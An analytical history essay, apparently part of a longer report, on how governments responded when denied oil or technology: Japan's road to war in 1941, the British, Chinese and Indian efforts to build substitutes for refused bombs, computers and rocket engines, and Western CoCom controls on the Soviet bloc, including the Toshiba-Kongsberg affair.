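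Later results support him. In 1943 synthetic production reached about 1 million barrels, just 8 percent of the target, according to Penn State's summary. At roughly seven and a half barrels to the ton, that was about 130,000 tons, less than 3 percent of the 5 million tons Suzuki expected Japan to use in the second year of war. Even the implied target of some 12.5 million barrels would have supplied only a third of that amount. Japan might have done somewhat better in peacetime, since the war competed for the same steel, labor and machinery, but no plausible improvement would have replaced imports before the stocks ran out.

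### The case against waiting

Japan could also have kept its army in China, rationed its remaining oil and hoped for better terms. But the cutoff affected far more than fuel. Jeffrey Record estimates that the freeze, together with similar British and Dutch measures, destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade. Tojo asked whether the public could endure such austerity for long, and feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years.

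Waiting would also have meant giving up a favorable moment. *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), a late October study by the liaison conference, noted that German troops were approaching Moscow and concluded that Germany was unlikely to make peace with Britain or the Soviet Union. Britain would therefore have few ships to spare for Asia. Hara worried that if Japan went to war with the United States, Washington might offer Germany peace and leave Japan isolated, but he still agreed to the war.

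Nomura warned in September that the United States could get everything it would want from a war, without bloodshed, by keeping up the economic pressure and avoiding fighting. His warning is a better argument against waiting than Nagano's claim on December 1 that the United States and Britain had already decided to fight. Roosevelt and his military chiefs wanted to concentrate on Germany and saw nothing to gain from a Pacific war. Japan's leaders had good reason to expect a long decline but much less reason to expect an American attack. If they had ruled out an attack, they could have chosen to remain at peace and accept a weaker Japan.

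### Why Japan attacked the United States as well

The oil was in a Dutch colony, so Japan might have tried to seize it without attacking American territory, as Roosevelt feared. In early December he privately promised the British that the United States would fight if Japan attacked British or Dutch territory, but he did not know how to persuade Congress to declare war over European colonies. In August the House of Representatives had extended the draft by a single vote.

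After the freeze, the Japanese army and navy compared four routes to the oil, as *Shift of Emphasis* recounts. They dismissed a direct attack on the Dutch East Indies because it would leave strong American and British bases behind the invading forces. The navy preferred to begin with the American-held Philippines and advance through Borneo and Java to Malaya. The army wanted to begin with Malaya and leave the Philippines until last, which might delay war with the United States. But planners feared that whichever place they attacked last would by then be too strong to take. By mid-August they had settled on attacking Malaya and the Philippines at the same time.

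The navy also believed that the United States would certainly fight if Japan attacked Britain. According to Record, Japanese leaders seem not to have realized how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get a declaration of war. If they had understood American politics better, they might have risked leaving the Philippines alone, though this would have left an American base beside their main supply route.

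Yamamoto planned the attack on Hawaii to disable the American Pacific Fleet for about six months while Japan conquered Southeast Asia. Roosevelt had kept the fleet at Pearl Harbor since the spring of 1940 to deter a Japanese advance. Yamamoto remarked that moving the fleet close enough to strike Japan had also put it within Japan's reach.

### The last proposals and the Hull note

Tojo's government set aside the September decision and studied the question again. On November 5 an imperial conference decided to go to war at the beginning of December unless diplomacy succeeded by midnight on November 30. Army planners expected to take the Philippines in 53 days, Malaya in 100 and the Dutch East Indies in 150.

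The conference also approved two offers to the United States. Under Plan A, Japan would withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace settlement but keep some in north China, Inner Mongolia and the island of Hainan. Those troops would stay for about 25 years, according to JACAR's *The 7th Imperial Conference*. Japan would leave Indochina once the war in China ended or the region was at peace.

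Plan B was a more limited deal. Japan and the United States would promise not to advance by force in Southeast Asia or the South Pacific, except in Indochina. They would help each other obtain goods from the Dutch East Indies and restore trade, including American oil sales, to what it had been before the freeze. Japan could offer to move its troops from southern to northern Indochina, which would have partly reversed the occupation that set off the freeze. In return, the United States would do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China. Tokyo wanted 4 million tons of American oil a year, about four-fifths of what it had been using.

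Nomura presented Plan A on November 7 and Plan B on November 20. Hull rejected Plan B at once because he took its clause on China to mean that Washington must stop helping Chiang Kai-shek, China's leader. Record considers the Japanese terms impossible for Roosevelt to accept, but he also criticizes Washington for refusing even a temporary return to the situation before July. Nomura favored such a return, and the heads of the American army and navy supported it because they wanted time to strengthen the Philippines. Record's two judgments can both be right, since Japan might have withdrawn from southern Indochina in return for some oil, but its condition about China made that exchange much harder.

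In early November Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, also warned Washington by cable that Japan might make an all-out attempt to free itself from foreign embargoes, even at the risk of national suicide, rather than yield to pressure.

On November 26 Hull gave Nomura and a second envoy, Saburo Kurusu, the American terms, now known as the Hull note. As Tojo later summarized them, Japan would have to withdraw all its troops from China unconditionally, abandon the Chinese government it had set up in Nanjing and nullify its alliance with Germany and Italy. Japanese leaders could not agree whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had held for ten years. When Hara asked on December 1, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo said he was not sure but believed it did. *Shift of Emphasis* states as fact that the note covered Manchuria. The uncertainty made the terms look even worse, but nobody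 in Tokyo seems to have put off the decision for war in order to ask Hull what he meant.

Tokyo had decided three weeks before Hull's note to fight if it had no agreement by its own deadline, so the note did not make Japan choose war. The carriers bound for Hawaii sailed on the day Hull delivered it. But Japan could still have called them back, and on December 1 Tojo promised to stop operations if the United States accepted Japan's demands before fighting began. The note ended the chance of a limited deal and gave those who already favored war their strongest argument. On November 27, a liaison conference concluded that war was inevitable.

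The imperial conference of December 1 made the decision final. According to JACAR's *The 8th Imperial Conference*, Tojo argued that war was the only way left to break the deadlock. Hara expected early victories but warned that Japan would find a long war extremely difficult, because it could not stockpile enough materials. He consented because he saw no alternative. The emperor did not speak. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor from the air on December 7 and the Philippines within hours.

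### Did the embargo cause the war?

The timing is the best evidence that the embargo led Japan to choose war. In March 1941 the Japanese navy had only what *Shift of Emphasis* describes as an extremely rough study of a war against both the United States and Britain, and Japan still hoped to negotiate for Dutch oil. Within about three weeks of the freeze, the army and navy agreed on the outline of an attack, and at every later conference officials discussed how quickly the oil was running out. Record quotes the political scientist Bruce Russett's conclusion that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo. The fear of losing trade for good is also central to Dale Copeland's theory of why states that depend on trade go to war.

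The records are biased. The two postwar histories give the Japanese military's account, and the military had every reason to present the war as forced on it. Officials at the conferences were also trying to win an argument, and an approaching fuel shortage was more persuasive than the army's wish to stay in China. But the shortage was real, and the American studies from the spring of 1941 had predicted the same response.

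The opposing evidence begins well before the freeze. In *The Pacific War*, a chapter of its judgment, the Tokyo war crimes tribunal found that Japan had decided by October 1940 to occupy Singapore, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies while trying to avoid war with the United States and the Soviet Union. In July 1940 Japan had refused an American proposal for an agreement to preserve the status quo in the Pacific, because its leaders did not want to limit what they could do in the Indies. The judges were deciding whether Japan's leaders had planned aggression, so they may have made its policy look more settled than it was. Even so, the refusal shows that a year before Japan lost American oil, it wanted to keep the option of expanding south.

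The decision of July 2, 1941, is harder to interpret. It committed Japan to advance south and included a promise that Japan "will not hesitate to declare war against Britain and the United States." *Period of Tension* plays this down, arguing that the conference authorized only the move into southern Indochina and that the threat of war applied to Britain. It also reports that Japanese leaders saw no more than an even chance that Washington would respond by breaking off economic relations. On this account, they did not choose war in July, but they knowingly took a large risk of losing their oil supply to gain bases closer to another country's oil.

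Japan's political system also tended to remove leaders who were willing to compromise. The army and its supporters forced out Prime Minister Mitsumasa Yonai in July 1940 because they thought he was too passive to exploit the German victories in Europe. Konoe fell in October 1941 after failing to win Tojo's consent to a withdrawal. Hard-liners sometimes lost office too. In July 1941 Konoe reorganized his cabinet to remove Yosuke Matsuoka, his foreign minister, who opposed concessions to Washington. The freeze came eight days after the new cabinet took office, and by October its moderates had not secured any oil.

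The oil cutoff explains much of the timing of Japan's attack. Falling stocks made war in December look better than war in March, although American shipbuilding, the weather and fear of a Soviet attack also encouraged haste. The cutoff also explains the main target, the Dutch East Indies, which had oil to replace what Japan had lost. It does not explain why Japan was fighting in China, why it would not leave, or why it had allied itself with Germany. The attack on the United States also depended on the belief that Japan could not fight Britain without fighting America.

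If the oil had kept flowing, Japan would probably have continued to press southward, since it had wanted the region before the freeze. But it would have had less reason to hurry and more to lose by attacking the United States. The cutoff therefore probably provoked the war that began in December 1941, though it is less certain that the two countries would otherwise have avoided war altogether.

Record thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, given Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Germany. But he argues that Washington might have avoided it by accepting some Japanese control of Manchuria and north China. He believes Japan's leaders acted out of pride as well as economic fear. He quotes Nagano as saying that Japan would rather go down fighting than surrender without a struggle, because surrender would ruin the nation spiritually as well as physically.

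The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, puts more weight on calculation. He rejects the common view that the decision was irrational and describes a long and painful debate between "two repugnant alternatives." He considers a decision rational if leaders consciously choose what best serves a consistent set of values. Japan's leaders met that standard. They compared their options for months, and they valued the empire so much that going to war for a small chance of keeping it could be better than complying and almost certainly losing it.

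Japan's choice may have been consistent, but it rested on bad information. Many Japanese officers believed, based on little more than prejudice, that Americans were too divided and too fond of comfort to endure a long war. The hope of a negotiated peace depended on that belief. The army, which had done the most to rule out a withdrawal from China, never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy.

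## Governments that built what they were refused, 1946 to 2014

Japan could not make enough oil from coal before its stocks ran out. Britain, China, France and India had more time when other governments refused them bombs, computers and rocket engines. They were asking for things their armed forces did not yet have, so a refusal did not weaken them or limit how long they could still fight. None went to war over it. All four tried to build substitutes, and the successful efforts took between about four years and more than twenty. Several had begun before the refusal, which makes it harder to tell what the refusal changed.

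### Britain's atomic bomb

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and their government expected the collaboration to continue. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries ended it, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, apparently because someone had misfiled it, thinking the code name Tube Alloys had to do with naval guns.

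In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with any other country. According to a history from Harvard's Belfer Center, anyone who passed on restricted data could face the death penalty. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022) describes several American motives. The armed forces wanted sole control of the weapons, the Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly as leverage over Moscow, and a spy scandal in Canada had exposed a British scientist as a Soviet agent. American officials also knew that Britain was the country most likely to build a bomb next, and they did not think helping it was in their interest.

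British officials made contingency plans for producing plutonium in September 1945, and in December a cabinet committee approved a reactor for the purpose, eight months before the McMahon Act. On January 8, 1947, a committee that met only once formally decided to develop a bomb. Two economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, had argued the previous October that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Neither attended the January meeting, and the government's historians do not think this was a coincidence.

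Britain tested its bomb on October 3, 1952, six years and two months after the Act. Churchill, by then prime minister again, told Parliament that the work had cost "well over £100 million" and that he was astonished his predecessors had spent so much without Parliament knowing (Hansard, 1952).

The refusal made the work harder and changed some of its engineering. British scientists who were still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier. Engineers at Windscale, the plutonium site, wanted to cool their reactors with helium, but most of the world's supply was American and the US government would not sell it for weapons work. They used air instead, and in October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire.

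After the British program had succeeded, the engineer Leonard Owen called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it forced the British to think for themselves, according to the UK Defence Journal. At the time, however, British ministers kept trying to restore cooperation. In late 1949 the United States offered to make American bombs available if Britain ended its own program. The British government refused because it did not think a first-class power should depend on others for such a weapon. It proposed instead to stop making bombs at home in return for a full exchange of information and a stock of American bombs under British control. That would have armed Britain sooner, but senior American officials opposed it, and the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs in early 1950 ended the idea. The American refusal therefore probably delayed the first British-controlled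 bomb and made Britain's own weapons industry larger than it would otherwise have been.

Britain exploded a megaton hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and Congress lifted the ban on weapons cooperation with Britain the next summer. By then Britain had built much of what the ban was meant to withhold. A contributor to a British Academy discussion attributes Congress's decision to the competence Britain's tests had shown.

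### China's atomic and hydrogen bombs

China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, when they had almost no nuclear industry. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian records to show that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped them because he was fighting rivals in Moscow and wanted Mao Zedong's political support. In October 1957 he agreed to supply enrichment equipment, missiles and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints. Moscow still limited its help, allowing its experts to lecture only on a bomb design from 1951.

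On June 20, 1959, the Soviet Central Committee (1959) told Beijing that it would not send the model bomb, because doing so could wreck the talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva. Shen and Xia give more weight to events of the previous year. China had shelled the island of Jinmen, off Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev feared that Mao would draw him into a war with the United States. China had also been slow to hand over an unexploded American Sidewinder missile, which reached Moscow without a crucial part of its heat-seeking system. The model bomb, meanwhile, had sat under guard in sealed railcars for about half a year. By August 23, 1960, every Soviet expert in China's nuclear industry had gone home.

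The Soviet experts left behind an unfinished industry. Of the 30 projects that Moscow had promised to help build, nine were complete and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. But the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was one of the more advanced projects, and its building was complete and largely equipped when the experts left, according to NSI (2021). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* dates the start of work on the plutonium reactor to 1960 and the reactor's startup to October 1966. China therefore used uranium for its first bomb. Lanzhou began producing uranium at 90 percent enrichment on January 14, 1964, according to *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China*, and China tested the bomb on October 16, five years and four months after the Soviet letter. The Chinese had named the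 device "596" because Moscow sent the letter in June 1959.

In the Soviet letter of June 1959, Moscow estimated that China would need at least two more years to produce material for a bomb. It took four and a half, so by this rough measure the withdrawal may have delayed China by up to two and a half years. But Premier Zhou Enlai's plan of July 1959 allowed eight years, and China finished well ahead of it. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports the view of two Chinese scholars that the program stayed on course for a test in 1964 or 1965.

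Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed China considerably but may have strengthened Mao's determination. That determination had little room to grow, since Chinese guidelines of July 1958, a year before the refusal, already ranked the bomb above every other national project. Shen and Xia also think China could not have tested in 1964 without the earlier Soviet aid. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal a blunder that came too late to stop the program and deprived Moscow of its leverage.

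Outsiders could only infer what China spent on the bomb. *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (Barnett, 1966), a US Army War College essay, works from the cost of the plants that any nuclear weapons program requires. Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* gives a Western estimate of $4.1 billion, an enormous sum for a country that went through a famine in the same years.

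The refusal hindered China's work on the hydrogen bomb much less. Zhang (2024) explains in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* that the 1957 agreement had also covered a "layer-cake" bomb, which alternates layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Chinese physicists somehow obtained the design anyway, studied it for about a year, and decided it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb.

They then searched the foreign press. One group borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library and found only one useful sentence, which credited the American bomb to a brilliant idea of Edward Teller's without explaining it. Magazine photographs offered a better clue, because many nuclear missiles looked like long cylinders, while a layer-cake bomb would be a large sphere. In early 1965 the nuclear ministry set 1968 as its target for a hydrogen bomb, but China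 tested its first in December 1966. The test came 26 months after China's first atomic bomb, a shorter interval than for any of the other four early nuclear powers.

### French and Indian computers

France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and wanted a national force outside NATO's control. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made opposing such forces American policy. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk took this to mean that officials should take care to deny France significant help. They withheld, among other things, the Control Data 6600, then the world's fastest computer, which France's atomic energy commission wanted for its work on a hydrogen bomb.

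In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a program to create a French computer industry. Two of the causes were the American refusal and General Electric's purchase, in 1964, of a controlling stake in Machines Bull, France's leading computer maker. The government merged several smaller firms into a new company, CII, and subsidized it. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the program's archives, describes how officials were drawn into an "arsenal" system, in which the state runs an industry as it would weapons production, though they had hoped to avoid one.

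CII began by selling an American design under license. It later made respectable business and scientific machines, but none that matched the 6600's successors, and in 1975 the government decided to merge it with a partly American-owned firm. By then France had spent about a decade building the company, but French weapons scientists still wanted to buy American computers.

French scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, four years after the White House memorandum, without the faster computer Washington had refused them. They already had a large IBM machine from before the ban. They also spent years looking for a workable design, and a faster computer could have helped them test designs but not come up with one. France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, longer than the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or China, and the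 lack of computing power may explain part of the delay.

The ban on computers for French weapons work outlasted de Gaulle and the test. Officials later discussed whether to lift it or allow a single exception. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger discussed a mid-1970s request to sell the weapons laboratories a newer Control Data machine, the 7600. He wrote that the French government attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to it.

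India met a similar refusal in the 1980s, twenty years after France did, when it asked to buy supercomputers from the American company Cray for weather forecasting and research. American officials worried that India would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles, or that the technology would leak to the Soviet Union. They approved a less powerful model than India wanted, for weather forecasting only and under strict supervision. Talks on a second machine, for a research institute in Bangalore, failed.

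In 1986 Indian aerospace engineers built a small parallel computer, which divides a problem among many processors. In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years and roughly 300–375 million rupees (somewhat more than $20 million) to reach supercomputer speeds by the same method. The center completed its computer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

Here the refusal clearly sped up the work and influenced the design. A Cray relied on a few very fast processors that India could not make, so the PARAM used many cheap ones bought from a British company. It was harder to program than a Cray and did poorly on problems that are hard to split into parallel tasks. India still depended on foreign chips, but these were ordinary commercial products with other buyers, so the United States would have found them much harder to withhold. France had no such alternative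 in 1966, because cheap microprocessors did not yet exist.

### India's cryogenic rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, so a rocket with a cryogenic upper stage can lift heavier satellites into high orbits. But it is difficult to build, because the hydrogen has to stay at about −253°C while pumps next to it spin tens of thousands of times a minute.

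In the early 1980s, a team at India's space agency, ISRO, recommended developing a cryogenic rocket engine, but ISRO decided that buying one would be quicker. It turned down American and European offers as too expensive. In January 1991 it signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two engines and the know-how to make more.

The United States objected that Russia's sale of rocket engine technology to India violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among Western countries to restrict missile exports. India replied that no army would want a missile that takes so long to fuel. That was a fair point about this engine, but some of the skills involved are useful for other rockets. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. Russia was short of money and eager to launch Western satellites and join the American space station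 project, so in July 1993 it agreed to withhold the know-how and sell India seven finished upper stages instead.

ISRO began developing its own cryogenic stage in 1994. That year, police arrested several people connected with the program, including its head, Nambi Narayanan, on spying charges that investigators later found to be false. The first flight of an Indian-built stage, in April 2010, failed when a fuel pump stopped. The second flight succeeded on January 5, 2014, twenty and a half years after Russia backed out. Indian reports put the development cost at about 3.4 billion rupees (around $75 million at the 2010 exchange rate), which excludes the value of the satellites that India paid foreign companies to launch in the meantime.

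The refusal surely slowed India down, but it accounts for only part of the twenty years. With Russian help, India's engineers might have produced the engine around the end of the 1990s. The seven Russian stages let India fly its new rocket from 2001, which made its own stage less urgent. They also determined much of the Indian stage's design, because it had to fit a rocket built around the Russian one.

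### Where refusal worked

South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops from the country. South Korea could not separate plutonium, so it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for South Korea's power reactors and perhaps the alliance. South Korea gave up the purchase in January 1976. Some research continued until President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979, and his successor ended it.

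Taiwan began work on nuclear weapons after China's 1964 test, and by 1973 it was running a Canadian research reactor that could produce plutonium. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 to stop all reprocessing, but it later resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor and dismantle its unfinished reprocessing facility.

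Dependence on a protector explains most of the difference. South Korea and Taiwan each faced a dangerous neighbor. Both relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and hoped it would defend them in a war. Washington could therefore practice compellence by threatening to take away what they already had, and its refusal to let them buy reprocessing equipment gave it time to make that threat. It could also offer them reassurance in return, since both wanted the bomb mainly as insurance against being abandoned, and building it would have led the United States to abandon them.

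Moscow had no such hold over China. It had already withdrawn its experts by the time China was working alone, and Mao did not want to rely on Soviet nuclear protection. Britain did depend on the United States, but this did not stop it from building the bomb because Washington never threatened to abandon it for doing so.

Domestic expertise only partly explains why some programs ended. South Korea needed a French plant, which made its program easy to find and stop. But Taiwan's scientists were probably within a few years of a bomb when they had to quit, so a lack of expertise cannot explain why they did.

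Pakistan also ordered a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s and lost it under American pressure. The United States cut off aid as well, but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and Washington needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan's leaders thought they needed a bomb to match India's and had little faith in American protection. Pakistan switched to enriching uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

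There may be more successes like South Korea's than historians have recorded. Governments that build a bomb announce it, but those that expect a refusal and never start a program leave little evidence.

### Satellites without American parts

Allies also build substitutes for things they can usually buy. France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch Symphonie, their experimental communications satellite of the early 1970s. The United States would launch it only if they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat, the US-dominated international satellite consortium. France had already wanted a European rocket, and the American condition strengthened its case. European governments approved the Ariane rocket in 1973, and it first flew in December 1979. By the mid-1980s it was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites, many of them for American customers.

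In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, after American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches. A European satellite with even one restricted American component needed US permission to fly on a Chinese rocket. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without such parts. The first of these was launched on a Chinese rocket in 2005. In a US government survey, American space companies blamed the rules for about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, though companies have reason to exaggerate such losses.

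The substitution was incomplete because Thales's satellites still contained restricted American electronics, which the supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly classified as unrestricted. In 2013 Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million, and Thales stopped offering those satellites. In 2014 Washington moved most commercial satellites back to looser controls, except for sales to China and a few other countries. The stricter rules had kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but they had also encouraged allies to do without American suppliers.

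A technology is harder to duplicate when the leading products change quickly and cost more each year. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced AI models. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that most of those countries cannot build their own equivalent. The cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power.

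### How long a substitute takes

| Substitute | Refusal or new rule | First success | Time between | Earlier work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian parallel supercomputer | About 1987 | 1991 | About 4 years | Small projects |
| Chinese atomic bomb | June 1959 | October 1964 | 5 years, 4 months | Yes, with Soviet help |
| Satellites without restricted American parts | March 1999 | April 2005 | About 6 years | Established industry |
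| British atomic bomb | August 1946 | October 1952 | 6 years, 2 months | Yes |
| Indian cryogenic engine | July 1993 | January 2014 | 20 years, 6 months | Mostly studies |

France is missing from the table because it never built an equivalent computer. The times run from the refusal to the first success, so they overstate the delay the refusal caused. Britain, for example, would have needed several years to build a bomb even with American help.

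The two Indian programs show that a country's general level of skill is a poor guide to how easily it can replace a technology it is refused. The computer engineers could buy their most difficult component and had to work out how to combine many of them, while the rocket engineers had to master materials, pumps and extreme cold themselves, and could discover some faults only by losing a rocket. Advanced chipmaking, which the Chinese company SMIC is now trying to do without the best foreign machines, looks more like the rocket engine.

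A substitute is also worth less if the leaders have moved on by the time it arrives. Britain's bomb was essentially a copy of a 1945 American design. Four weeks after Britain tested it, the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb, with a force of 10.4 megatons, and Britain had to start again. India's engine came much later but lost less of its value, because nothing better had replaced liquid hydrogen, the fuel American rockets had used since 1963.

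## Western export controls on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

Western governments coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, beginning in 1949, and the controls outlasted the Soviet Union. Soviet agents and middlemen obtained much of the technology the West withheld. The Soviet Union spent decades copying Western machines, but the original makers had usually improved them by the time the copies worked. It never went to war over the technology it could not obtain.

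### How CoCom worked

The United States began restricting strategic exports to the Soviet bloc in March 1948, and soon had little trade left to cut. According to the State Department's *Vulnerability of the Soviet Bloc to Existing and Tightened Western Economic Controls* (1951), American commercial exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe fell from $207.5 million in 1947 to $26.1 million in the first ten months of 1950. But the bloc, including China, still imported about $1.7 billion of goods from the rest of the world in 1950, so tighter American controls would achieve little unless other suppliers joined in.

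Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It was a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty because some members did not want to advertise that they discriminated against Communist countries. The members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and, from 1989, Australia. Their officials met in Paris and agreed on lists of arms, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses. Decisions had to be unanimous, so one government could block a new restriction or another member's request for an exception. Each government enforced the lists through its own laws, some of which covered products but not technical data.

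The allies generally wanted shorter control lists than Washington did. The CIA's *Consequences of a Relaxation of Non-Communist Controls on Trade* (1954) reported that most participating governments thought the controls did too little harm to Soviet power to justify the lost trade and the trouble at home. CoCom cut its lists that summer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* considers the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow embargo, one of CoCom's better periods.

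Members could also ask to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. During the détente of the 1970s they requested thousands of these exceptions a year. As Washington asked for more, its allies did too. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

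### From products to know-how

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually called the Bucy Report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who led the work. It argued that officials were spending too much time on exports of products and too little on exports of design and manufacturing knowledge. A buyer who gets only a product can use it, but one who learns to design and manufacture it can go on to make better ones, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back.

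Bucy's panel studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. The most effective were those in which the seller taught the buyer, such as handing over a ready-to-run factory or licensing a design with extensive training. Selling products without detailed maintenance data ranked near the bottom, along with brochures and trade exhibits. The panel thought taking a product apart rarely revealed how to make it. It was more worried about "keystone" equipment, the one specialized machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary tools.

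The panel also thought controls should protect breakthroughs more strictly than small improvements, which spread regardless of what governments do. It saw no value in a buyer's promise to use know-how only for civilian purposes.

Bucy's panel wanted tighter control of know-how and looser control of most products, but Washington did much more of the first than the second. The Defense Department drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List in fifteen broad areas, which *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* later described as covering virtually every known high technology. In the 1980s the department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The Bucy Report had partly supported this approach by arguing that even ordinary business computers would prepare Soviet society to use more advanced technology.

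### How the Soviet Union obtained Western technology

Smuggling began early. In April 1953 the CIA's *Probable Economic Effects of a Severance of East-West Trade* put unreported trade with the bloc at perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the official total. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire foreign technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were doing this worldwide, including some 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 in Tokyo. East European intelligence services helped, and Moscow paid them partly in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

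The agents bribed customs officials, set up dummy companies and routed purchases through third countries. Firms based in the United States and West Germany also willingly helped build the most advanced Soviet semiconductor plant. In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The CIA's *Dependence of Soviet Military Power on Economic Relations With the West* (1981) found that recent smuggling had concentrated on machines for making semiconductors, which suggests that Soviet buyers shared Bucy's view of what mattered.

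Copying was official policy in computers. At the end of 1969, the Soviet Union and its East European allies agreed to build a common family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360. Soviet engineers had their own designs, including the BESM-6, a fast scientific computer, but the Soviet models could not run each other's programs and had little software. A copy of the 360 could run the many programs already written for IBM machines. The first copies appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the 360 and two years after it announced the next generation.

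In a 1981 estimate, the CIA concluded that copying whole computer systems kept the Soviet Union permanently behind and that its engineers missed what they would have learned from original research. Export controls encouraged copying by limiting what Moscow could buy, but they did not force it to give up on Soviet designs. Moscow chose to do that, a decision many Soviet computer scientists opposed.

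### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

A submarine's propeller makes less noise if its blades are precisely shaped, which takes a very large computer-controlled milling machine. Around 1980, Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organization with KGB connections, went looking for one. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki then approached Toshiba Machine, which was half owned by the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

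In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 metric tons and could shape propellers up to 30 feet across. They could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, but CoCom rules banned the sale of machines with three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, two-axis model for a civilian electric utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for the simpler model.

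The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg employees restored the equipment to its full, illegal capability after it reached Leningrad. Toshiba Machine then sold four smaller machines for $10.7 million, calling them drilling machines, and the ministry again approved the export without question.

Accounts differ on how the West discovered the Toshiba violation. In one, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported them to CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the cause. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer whose name the agency has withheld, dates the first American intelligence to 1986. Japan rejected two American complaints that year, relying on information from Toshiba for the second rejection. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987. Japan began one only after the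 American press reported the story, and it admitted the violation that summer.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and a court convicted the company and two of its executives. Two executives of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. In the United States, a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and in August 1988 Congress imposed sanctions on the firms over the objections of the Reagan administration, which feared that punishing an ally's companies would make it harder to improve CoCom.

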